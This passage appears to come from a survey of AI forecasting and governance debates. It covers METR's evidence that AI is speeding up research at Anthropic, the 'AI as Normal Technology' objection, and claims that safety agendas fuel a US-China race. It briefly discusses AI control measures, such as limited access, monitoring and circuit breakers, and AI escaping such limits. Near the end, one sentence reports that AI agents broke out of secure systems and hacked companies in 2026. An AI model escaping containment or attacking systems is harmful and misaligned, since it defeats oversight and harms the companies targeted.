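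METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

Outsiders can't check the two parts of this that matter most for an intelligence explosion. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the full version, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

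Mowshowitz also points out that a single large jump, from the model Mythos, could explain the scores of Anthropic's public models, with the pace otherwise unchanged. A single jump wouldn't suggest a feedback loop. The scores of unreleased models make this explanation much less convincing, but those scores also come from Anthropic.

Research at Anthropic has therefore probably sped up, though it is uncertain by how much. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole, and weaker still for work that is hard to score.

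### Why a doubling would be a large effect

Cotra argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled overall progress. Her argument has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from training compute and algorithms together. Compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. She estimates that they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, and widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of AI's contribution is uncertain.
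2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. That could bring the total to about 10 times.

The first step agrees fairly well with other figures. Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware, spending and algorithms imply that algorithms would have to improve about 3.2 times as fast to double the overall rate. Using Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate for algorithms instead lowers this to 2.7 times.

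Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold gain, close to her result. This is weak support for her result because people judge their own productivity poorly. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

A tenfold gain is also hard to reconcile with how agents performed when working alone. If researchers used to spend a tenth of their time on decisions that AI can't speed up, AI can make their work at most ten times faster, even if it does everything else instantly. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly at such decisions. The newest internal models may be much better at them, or the decisions may take very little time. The gain in labour may also be well below tenfold and chips may matter less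 than Cotra assumes, which would make a software explosion easier.

Anthropic's account of its own training supports the idea that recent gains come mostly from better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. That figure is only about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, but still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His figures show how efficient the algorithms have become, but they don't measure how much AI contributed to the improvement.

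They also weaken plans that rely on watching large data centres. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that secret projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Another replied that Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models, and that the strongest may have needed much more.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

While AI is taking over research work, it adds a large new source of labour, so progress speeds up whatever the value of r, even if each discovery is much harder than the last. The value of r determines whether progress keeps accelerating only once AI is doing nearly all the work. One fast year in which people still direct the research is therefore consistent with either a later explosion or a later slowdown.

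Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction. He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but has become only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links and asks what METR's findings imply for each:

| Link in the loop | Davidson's view after METR's findings |
|---|---|
| Better AI supplies more research labour | Much stronger than he thought |
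| More labour raises total research effort, despite limited chips | Stronger, but chips could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces better AI | A little stronger |

On the strictest view of bottlenecks, the scarcest input sets the pace, so extra labour would have achieved very little without faster growth in compute. A doubling of progress is strong evidence against that view, but much weaker evidence that chips won't become a bottleneck at five or ten times the old pace, which an explosion would require. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of the question is redacted.

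Some algorithmic improvements help mainly in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient, but makes runs that are 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. If researchers measure the gain on the large run and credit all of it to the algorithm, they overlook the contribution of the extra chips. Estimates of r from such data would be too high if the largest runs stopped growing.

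Davidson thinks this weakens the case for an explosion only slightly. He guesses that AI companies internally measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He asks companies to publish the data that would test this guess.

Davidson concludes it "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if the loop then faded, and he doubts the world could handle that either. If he is right, governments have reason to prepare for rapid change before anyone settles the value of r.

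### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project reacted more strongly to METR's findings. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI researchers that a company would choose to keep over human ones, even if it could employ the best people in the world. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance that this would happen before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

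They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Main evidence | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | METR's estimate of recent progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how productive staff say AI makes them | Self-reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much research AI does | A graph published by Anthropic | Late 2027 |
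| Run the group's own model, keeping only results that match the recent speed-up | METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |

The dates agree quite well, but the methods aren't independent, because they draw heavily on evidence about one company. The group's own model had also just underestimated the speed-up. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of one this large by November. Keeping only the results that match METR's estimate corrects the starting point, but may not fix whatever caused the error. Lifland and colleagues examined possible causes without reaching a firm conclusion.

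Others had also expected too little. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Anthropic came closer. About six weeks before METR's report, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for its Opus 5.5 model. Mowshowitz argues that outsiders shouldn't have been so surprised, because people inside the companies had already been warning that timelines were short.

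These misses are a good reason not to dismiss a forecast just because it sounds extreme. They are less useful for judging an intelligence explosion, because nobody has yet seen what happens to progress once AI does all the research.

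## The objection that AI spreads slowly

Faster AI research changes the world only when people use what it produces. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades. They call AI "normal" but expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet. They think its benefits and dangers come mainly from its use, so people will have time to shape its effects even if the technology improves very quickly.

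### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages, each with its own speed limits. The examples below come from slides with the same title that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Cost, hardware, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Making the product reliable, and learning things nobody has written down |
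| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning new skills and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Reorganising firms and changing laws |

The second stage can take much longer than the first. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more places and collect more data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on a real road can kill people. A tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis had a different problem. It did well in Epic's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

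Electricity is the objection's main precedent for the later stages of AI's spread. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists still couldn't find much effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Suppose a technology takes two years to invent, three to turn into products and fifteen to spread. If AI made the first two stages ten times faster, the total would only fall from 20 years to 15.5. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor worry much less than Forethought does about how fast AI research is moving.

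Unlike electricity, AI reaches people through devices they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool isn't the same as using it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The survey paper estimates that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, assuming that AI makes an hour's work about 25% more productive.

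### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they doubt that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Prehistoric humans had much the same brains as modern humans but couldn't alter the climate, because they lacked modern tools and knowledge. A very capable AI might likewise have little power if people limited its access to money, machines and networks.

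Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into keeping capable systems from becoming powerful, whereas most alignment research tries to make powerful systems safe. They would give each system only the access it needs for its task, monitor what it does, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically.

This plan requires people to keep up with what the systems are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can if they use AI themselves. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests. The debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to doubt the prediction about persuasion. The AI beat elite debaters largely by supplying more information faster, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think human slowness rarely matters. But the participants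 lost nothing by changing their opinions, so the experiments didn't test whether AI could persuade people to act against their own interests.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project agrees that these controls would help while AI is close to human level. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops most criminals but wouldn't stop a determined foreign intelligence service. Governments that face such opponents also check whether their own staff are loyal, and the equivalent for AI is alignment. The comparison is apt if superintelligence is possible, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Much of the dispute about control is therefore about how capable AI can become.

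### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Nonproliferation policies instead limit who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities, for example through export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would have to become harsher over time, because knowledge of how to build AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. MIRI's draft treaty faces this problem, so it also restricts research. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the effort into defences that still work after dangerous capabilities have spread.

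They also think a model often can't tell whether it is helping a criminal. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or from someone trying to steal passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training can stop the theft whoever wrote the message. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whether or not the buyer used AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic restrictions would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Licences would leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would depend on the same model and share its weaknesses, as computers running Windows once shared the flaws that let worms spread. Fewer independent researchers could study the best models. People who protect software and hospitals might lose useful tools, while determined attackers trained their own models. Restrictions would also give more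 control to a few companies and governments, and Narayanan and Kapoor count concentrated power, surveillance and inequality among the main dangers of a normal technology.

Much of what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend in "AI as Normal Technology" would help whether or not AI spreads slowly, including research on risks, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they acknowledge that some of their other proposals, such as encouraging open models and competition, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and prepare to change course. Changing course may come too late for open models, because nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded.

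### When is an intervention extraordinary?

The journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay as one of the best pieces of writing on AI and accepted its account of slow effects on jobs. He was less convinced about safety, and thought AI's dangers could justify extraordinary government action. In their 2026 reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

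- It restricts people because of harm that somebody expects, before there is evidence that the harm will happen.
- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the better its justification must be. MIRI's Halt has the first two, but would avoid the third if legislatures approved the treaty. A national AGI project that a president started with emergency powers could have all three. But mandatory screening of DNA orders is also precautionary and burdens innocent companies. This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's treatment of the marks as a spectrum, but it means the marks aren't enough to determine which precautions are worthwhile.

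Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear weapons to show how much effort nonproliferation can take. Limiting the spread of these weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They say AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. That claim is too strong for training the largest models, which still requires large numbers of advanced chips from very few factories. It is much more convincing for a finished model, which people can copy like any other file.

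They also concede in their reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect gradual effects on employment, but not few attacks. Their case about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders and on how well governments prepare. They point out that defenders have for years used automated tools to find software flaws, often with better access to the systems than attackers have.

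Slow adoption could make attacks more dangerous. A criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need a budget, a contractor and new procedures before it can use the same model for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and admit that the US government isn't known for strengthening such defences well. They think restrictions on the best models can give defenders at most a few extra months. In a fast takeoff, attackers would gain much more capability in those months, but hospitals wouldn't prepare any faster.

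### An explosion inside a few companies

An intelligence explosion could happen before most of the economy had changed, because it requires only a few AI companies to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive adopters determine the pace, and it is most concerned with adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models. In the earlier example, a company that needed only a month to start using its own invention could skip making products and waiting for customers. Making invention ten times faster would then cut the cycle from 25 months to about three and a half.

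Adoption might be even faster when the users are AIs. A company with thousands of AI research agents could switch them to a better model without persuading or retraining people, though it would still need to test the change.

Armed forces may also adopt AI quickly, especially during a war. The AI Futures Project cites $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. The contracts don't show how much soldiers use the systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't offer much reassurance about autonomous weapons or military coups, because their original essay deliberately leaves out military AI.

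*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) responds to the argument about AI companies. It says that AI can't overcome every external limit by improving its own design, because it also needs real-world experience, customers and permission to act. It applies this even to AI that improves itself, but acknowledges in a footnote that its view is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds.

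In 2026 they gave that possibility more weight. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers, said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, then announced a research organisation, STABL, that will measure both progress towards self-improvement and AI's effects on society.

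The argument from external limits is much more convincing for medicine than for AI research. A drug trial has to follow patients over time, while an AI researcher can run most experiments on a computer. External limits could still keep a superintelligence from transforming hospitals and factories quickly. But they wouldn't necessarily stop a company from building one, or stop the superintelligence from stealing money or breaking into military systems.

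### Preparing for a case that may not happen

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning one that further research might show to be zero. They also reject estimates of its probability, because there is no comparable series of past events to base them on. The AI Futures Project replies with the example of early 2020, when some people extrapolated the growth in Covid cases, while others thought a global pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions, and those who waited for proof prepared too late.

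That is a good argument against doing nothing, but Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prepare. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to restrict AI before the evidence is clearer. An early warning system costs little if no explosion comes, while a halt of several years could cost a great deal.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two camps agree on. Both think that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it arrived within a decade. They agree that alignment remains unsolved and that today's AI shouldn't control critical systems. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. They also agree that a secret intelligence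 explosion would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen.

These agreements support much of the work on inspecting AI companies and publishing what they find. Both camps also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but that forecast now looks weaker because the AI Futures Project's newer forecasts put the automation of AI research in 2027.

### What the economic data can decide

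By August 2026, about 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). The 33% figure dates from roughly the same time as the survey that found 40% using generative AI, so the results depend partly on what the surveys ask. Surveys of doctors differ even more. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite one in which about 12% asked AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

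AI use has grown faster than its measurable benefits. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, says that almost 90% of companies use AI and 6% see results. According to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies* (2026), the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, finds no financial payoff outside the technology industry and no sign of faster productivity growth.

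The labour market also looks fairly ordinary. Thompson notes that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs recently seemed vulnerable.

These figures are evidence against the view that capable AI would transform the economy almost immediately. They can't settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because both camps expected AI to spread gradually before strong AGI. The Apollo finding also excludes technology companies, where an explosion would begin. Evidence that research is accelerating inside those companies is much more relevant, as data on how quickly armed forces adopt new models would be.

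### Which questions survive

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly, some of the agendas' questions become less urgent and others hardly change, depending on how much each relies on widespread use of AI.

| Question | Effect of the objection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How could institutions cope with a century of progress in a decade? | Defeats it | Trials, factories and laws would spread the changes over a much longer period |
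| Who should own resources in space if robots can soon mine them? | Defeats the case for urgency | Large-scale mining needs an industrial explosion first |
| What should governments do if most jobs disappear in the 2030s? | Defeats it | Firms would take decades to reorganise |
| Could a leader replace the officials and workers who might resist a coup? | Weakens it | Replacing them would take years, though armies might move faster |
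| Should governments halt AI development? | Weakens it | Limits on access might contain capable systems, but a company could still build one that escapes them |
| Can software improvements sustain an explosion? | Leaves it alone | A few companies could find out by themselves |
| How can auditors find secret loyalties, and how can companies protect their weights? | Leaves it alone | The danger begins inside the company |
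| How can societies stop AI-assisted hacking and biological attacks? | Leaves it alone | Attackers don't need anyone else to adopt AI |

If the objection is right, Forethought's work on adopting protective tools becomes more important. Building a better AI adviser or security system won't be enough if officials and hospitals are slow to use it. Somebody also has to change purchasing rules, train staff and test the tools in ordinary work before an emergency.

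## The objection that these agendas feed an arms race

If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a lead of a few months shouldn't decide much. But governments might still race for that lead if they believe it would be decisive. Some critics say the research encourages this belief and so makes rivals race, whether or not the lead would be decisive.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

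Scholars of international relations call part of this process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A political actor declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as their nation. If the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that people would normally reject. The threat doesn't have to be real or large. From 1994 to 2004, terrorists killed about 5,300 people a year worldwide, while traffic accidents killed about 150,000 a year in 56 countries, but only terrorism became a top security priority.

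*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to AGI and argues that abstract threats are easier to securitize because people have no direct experience that contradicts the warning. Security agencies also control much of the evidence, since they decide what to classify.

Aschenbrenner's case for a national AGI project fits the theory closely:

1. He declares the threat. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".
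2. He addresses an audience, mainly officials and people who might influence them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) gave him a wider one within weeks, quoting his prediction that superintelligence will be America's most important national defence project.
3. He proposes exceptional measures, including a merger of rival companies, military secrecy and trillions of dollars of spending.

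The audience has accepted only part of this. A congressional commission endorsed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the government didn't start one. The Trump administration has mostly used the race as a reason to remove rules. Arbel and Tokson (*The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026) object that using the race this way exempts AI from the cost-benefit analysis that every other technology gets. That exemption is also exceptional treatment, but it gives companies more freedom rather than giving the state more power.

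### How talk could start a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of a race was spreading. They considered the risks of both the rhetoric and an actual race, including conflict and less care over safety. In slides for a 2019 talk, Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested that a race could emerge once AGI seemed imminent and people thought no one could catch up with the winner.

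His 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, makes the stronger claim that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He thinks the real race is between American companies.

A small extension of Carlsmith's example shows how beliefs alone could start a race between countries. In that example, each country does best by copying its rival, so a government that can't see what its rival is doing has to guess. Suppose that if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. With Carlsmith's risks and the values used earlier, a government should rush if it thinks there is more than a 54% chance that its rival is rushing. Changing what its leaders believe about the stakes moves that threshold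 a long way:

| What leaders believe | Rush if the chance that the rival is rushing is above |
|---|---|
| The original example | 54% |
| A world led by the rival is worth 0.2 instead of 0.5 | 16% |
| The risk of extinction is 70% if they win the race and 80% if the rival does, instead of 50% and 60% | 79% |

Convincing leaders that a rival's victory would be a disaster makes them much more willing to race, and convincing them that misalignment is likely makes them less willing. Claims that the rival is already racing raise leaders' estimate of the chance that it is, so such claims have no effect on leaders who are already certain.

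Once one country speeds up, the other has real evidence of a race. Arbel and Tokson compare this to the security dilemma, in which each state's defensive measures look like a threat to the other. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes such a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's responses.

### Whether there is a prize to win

Arbel and Tokson also argue that the race has no finish line, because AI techniques spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. The leader's progress can therefore help its rivals catch up.

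This argument is weaker for an intelligence explosion. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They may be right, but if r in the toy model is well above 1, the gap between a leader and a follower a few months behind can keep widening.

Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might bring a decisive advantage, but argue that racing for it would still be a mistake. The US might lose the race. China might start a war to prevent an American victory, especially if it could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. Or both countries might lose control of what they build. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly calls the race self-defeating. This version of the criticism is harder to answer, because it holds even if the agendas' assumptions about takeoff are correct.

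### Whether China is racing

China's published plans show little sign of a race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative focuses on spreading AI through industry. In its five-year plan released in March 2026, China says only that it will explore ways to develop general AI. The government hasn't tried to pool the country's chips, which a serious state project would need to do.

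Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, do want to build AGI, but they have spent much less than their American competitors. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also think that AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world, so they have less reason to put all their resources into larger language models.

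This article isn't independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh, because it draws on a paper its author wrote with him. Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they say only that China isn't obviously racing in public, and a secret project wouldn't appear in a five-year plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion-yuan investment and a warning to Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US. Both are consistent with a race, but the investment could also be ordinary industrial policy, and the warning could reflect fear of espionage.

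Chinese state media blame Washington for the AI race. A Global Times article, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), quotes Chinese experts who say that winning the race wouldn't protect anyone from AI's dangers. The ruling party owns the newspaper, so the article is better evidence of what the Chinese government wants foreigners to hear than of what it plans.

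Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 said the new US AI Action Plan had made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, because it opened by declaring a race for global dominance. This is one person's account, but it describes the effect that the critics fear.

### What different agendas ask for

The charge fits some of the agendas much better than others.

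| | Aschenbrenner | Barnett and Scher | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main danger | China wins | Anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence | Countries fight over gains they could share |
| What governments should do | Build superintelligence first | Build an Off Switch, then halt | Agree on shares before anyone has won |
| How someone could use it to justify racing | Follow the advice | Keep the security measures and drop the halt | Decide to take the whole prize |

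Aschenbrenner names a rival and tells the US to beat it. In the example above, that advice would lower the threshold for rushing. His warnings about misalignment would raise it, but he treats the risk mainly as another reason to have a long lead.

Barnett and Scher ask for "urgent action" from the "US National Security community", but the action they want is preparation for a halt. Although they list an arms race among the drawbacks of a national project, they also ask how such a project might achieve a decisive strategic advantage. They want to know whether the plan could work, but an official who liked the plan could use the answer. Their point that an Off Switch would also help against terrorism may win over officials who don't worry about misalignment, but those officials would have little reason to go beyond monitoring chips and pursue a treaty.

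Writers who emphasise shared gains have a different problem. Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler, MacAskill and Moorhouse for the idea that abundance could largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict, but describing an enormous prize also gives ambitious leaders a reason to want all of it.

### Influence or coincidence

The best evidence that this research affected policy comes from the Biden administration. Transformer reports that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, short timelines, fast takeoffs and Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" became popular ideas in US policy circles. WIRED also traced much of the work behind the October 2022 chip export controls to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute.

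But the controls came a month before ChatGPT and nearly two years before Aschenbrenner's essays, so neither can have caused them. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) say that officials wanted to restrict the chips behind China's military modernisation, its surveillance systems and its wider economy. Officials could have had all of these aims without believing in AGI. Matheny's career shows that he knew the institute's ideas, but it doesn't show that the controls would have been different without them.

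Similar wording is even weaker evidence of influence. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official decided this was a sales pitch. The congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project therefore may not reflect Aschenbrenner's influence, even though it came five months after he published. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, calls for the "Free World" to win the AGI race. That phrase could come from Aschenbrenner or from seventy years of Cold War speeches.

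Officials can also adopt researchers' ideas without accepting their conclusions. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, in which a race leads to disaster, but he has warned that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the field's own term to argue for speed when he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, hold some AI safety organisations partly responsible for this kind of reasoning. They argue that these organisations and the AI companies used a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify weaker safety standards for military AI.

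The Trump administration's early record is the best evidence against the objection. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks defined winning as getting the world to use American technology. The administration also relaxed some controls on selling chips to China, which makes little sense if you believe the first country to reach AGI wins everything. But it still talked constantly about a race. If that belief were the main cause of race talk, the talk should have declined when these advisers arrived.

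Commercial interests explain much of the rest. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, and used the rivalry to support every policy it wanted. Opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". These arguments apply just as well if AI is a normal technology. However, the White House may be returning to the idea that AI is a decisive prize. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the administration now calls the technology "superintelligence".

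### The replies

People who defend the research point out that the race predates it. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) notes that Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world". That same year, China set its goal of leading the field by 2030, and by 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced AI initiatives. Aschenbrenner and MIRI's agenda therefore came too late to have started the race. Bostrom and his colleagues could have contributed to its start, since they were writing about races and decisive advantages in 2013 and 2014, but nobody has shown that Putin or Chinese planners took the idea from them. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* adds that people didn't usually describe the earlier competition as a race for total world domination. Researchers may therefore have raised the stakes of a race that others started.

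Another reply is that researchers' silence wouldn't slow anyone down. Companies would still build AI for profit, and officials would hear about China mainly from lobbyists. That is a good argument against silence, but researchers can explain why a fast takeoff would be dangerous without saying that one country has to develop advanced AI first.

The most hopeful reply is that fear can lead to arms control if both sides share it. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, though their arsenals kept growing for decades. In 2026, AI agents broke out of supposedly secure systems and hacked companies. Hyams (2026) reports in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* that soon afterwards Trump and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI policy at the White House. Liu and Widder (2026) expected the talks to continue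 in Shenzhen in November, according to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*. But talks are much easier to arrange than limits. Less than two weeks before the White House meeting, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down, and he answered that the US was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it there.

### What would settle the dispute

The memos behind the 2022 chip controls could help historians judge whether researchers influenced the policy. Researchers probably had some influence if early drafts discuss AGI and a decisive advantage, but the overlap with the agendas was probably a coincidence if the drafts mention only missiles and surveillance.

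China's next steps could help test the claim that talk of a race creates rivals. If Beijing starts pooling its chips and restricting what its scientists publish, internal documents that give American talk of dominance as the reason would support the critics. If the documents cite the chip controls instead, that would suggest American policy was the cause, though race talk may have helped produce that policy.

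Researchers could test the effect of language without waiting for archives. They could give current and former officials in both countries the same facts about AI, but randomly vary whether the text urges a national lead, a halt or a deal to share the gains. They could ask each official how likely the other country is to race, and whether their own country should fund a national project or accept inspections. If the text urging a halt increased support for inspections without increasing support for a race, MIRI would have a good answer to its critics. If all three texts made officials more eager to race, the critics would be right to worry even about researchers who want a halt.

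## How the assumptions shaped the questions, and choosing research that survives if they fail

Careful wording might keep an agenda from encouraging a race, but it wouldn't change the agenda's questions, which follow from what its writers expect to happen.

| Agenda | When AGI arrives | Takeoff | Main danger | Who decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Oxford work | Uncertain, perhaps decades away | Possibly very fast | The winner of a race neglects safety | The first team to finish |
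| National AGI project | About 2027 | Superintelligence by 2030 | China wins | The US government |
| MIRI's Halt | 2020s or 2030s | Under ten years, perhaps far less | Misaligned AI kills everyone | Governments acting together |
| Plan A | By about 2030 | Fast unless governments prevent it | People lose control, or someone seizes power | The US and China |
| Grand challenges | Within two decades, perhaps one | A century of progress in a decade | People handle rapid changes badly | Whoever holds power when it starts |

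The next table gives a typical question from each agenda and an estimate of how useful the answer would be if takeoff turned out to be slow.

| Agenda | Typical question | Worth if takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Early Oxford work | How can rivals avoid or end a race? | Most of it, because slow races can be dangerous too |
| National AGI project | How can a government measure and protect its lead? | Security research keeps its value, but plans for a merger lose most of theirs |
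| MIRI's Halt | How can inspectors check what chips are doing? | Most of it, if alignment is still very hard |
| Plan A | How can two rivals hold AI at an agreed level? | Much less, because there would be no explosion to prevent |
| Grand challenges | Whom should military AI obey? | Most of it, though questions about asteroids could wait |

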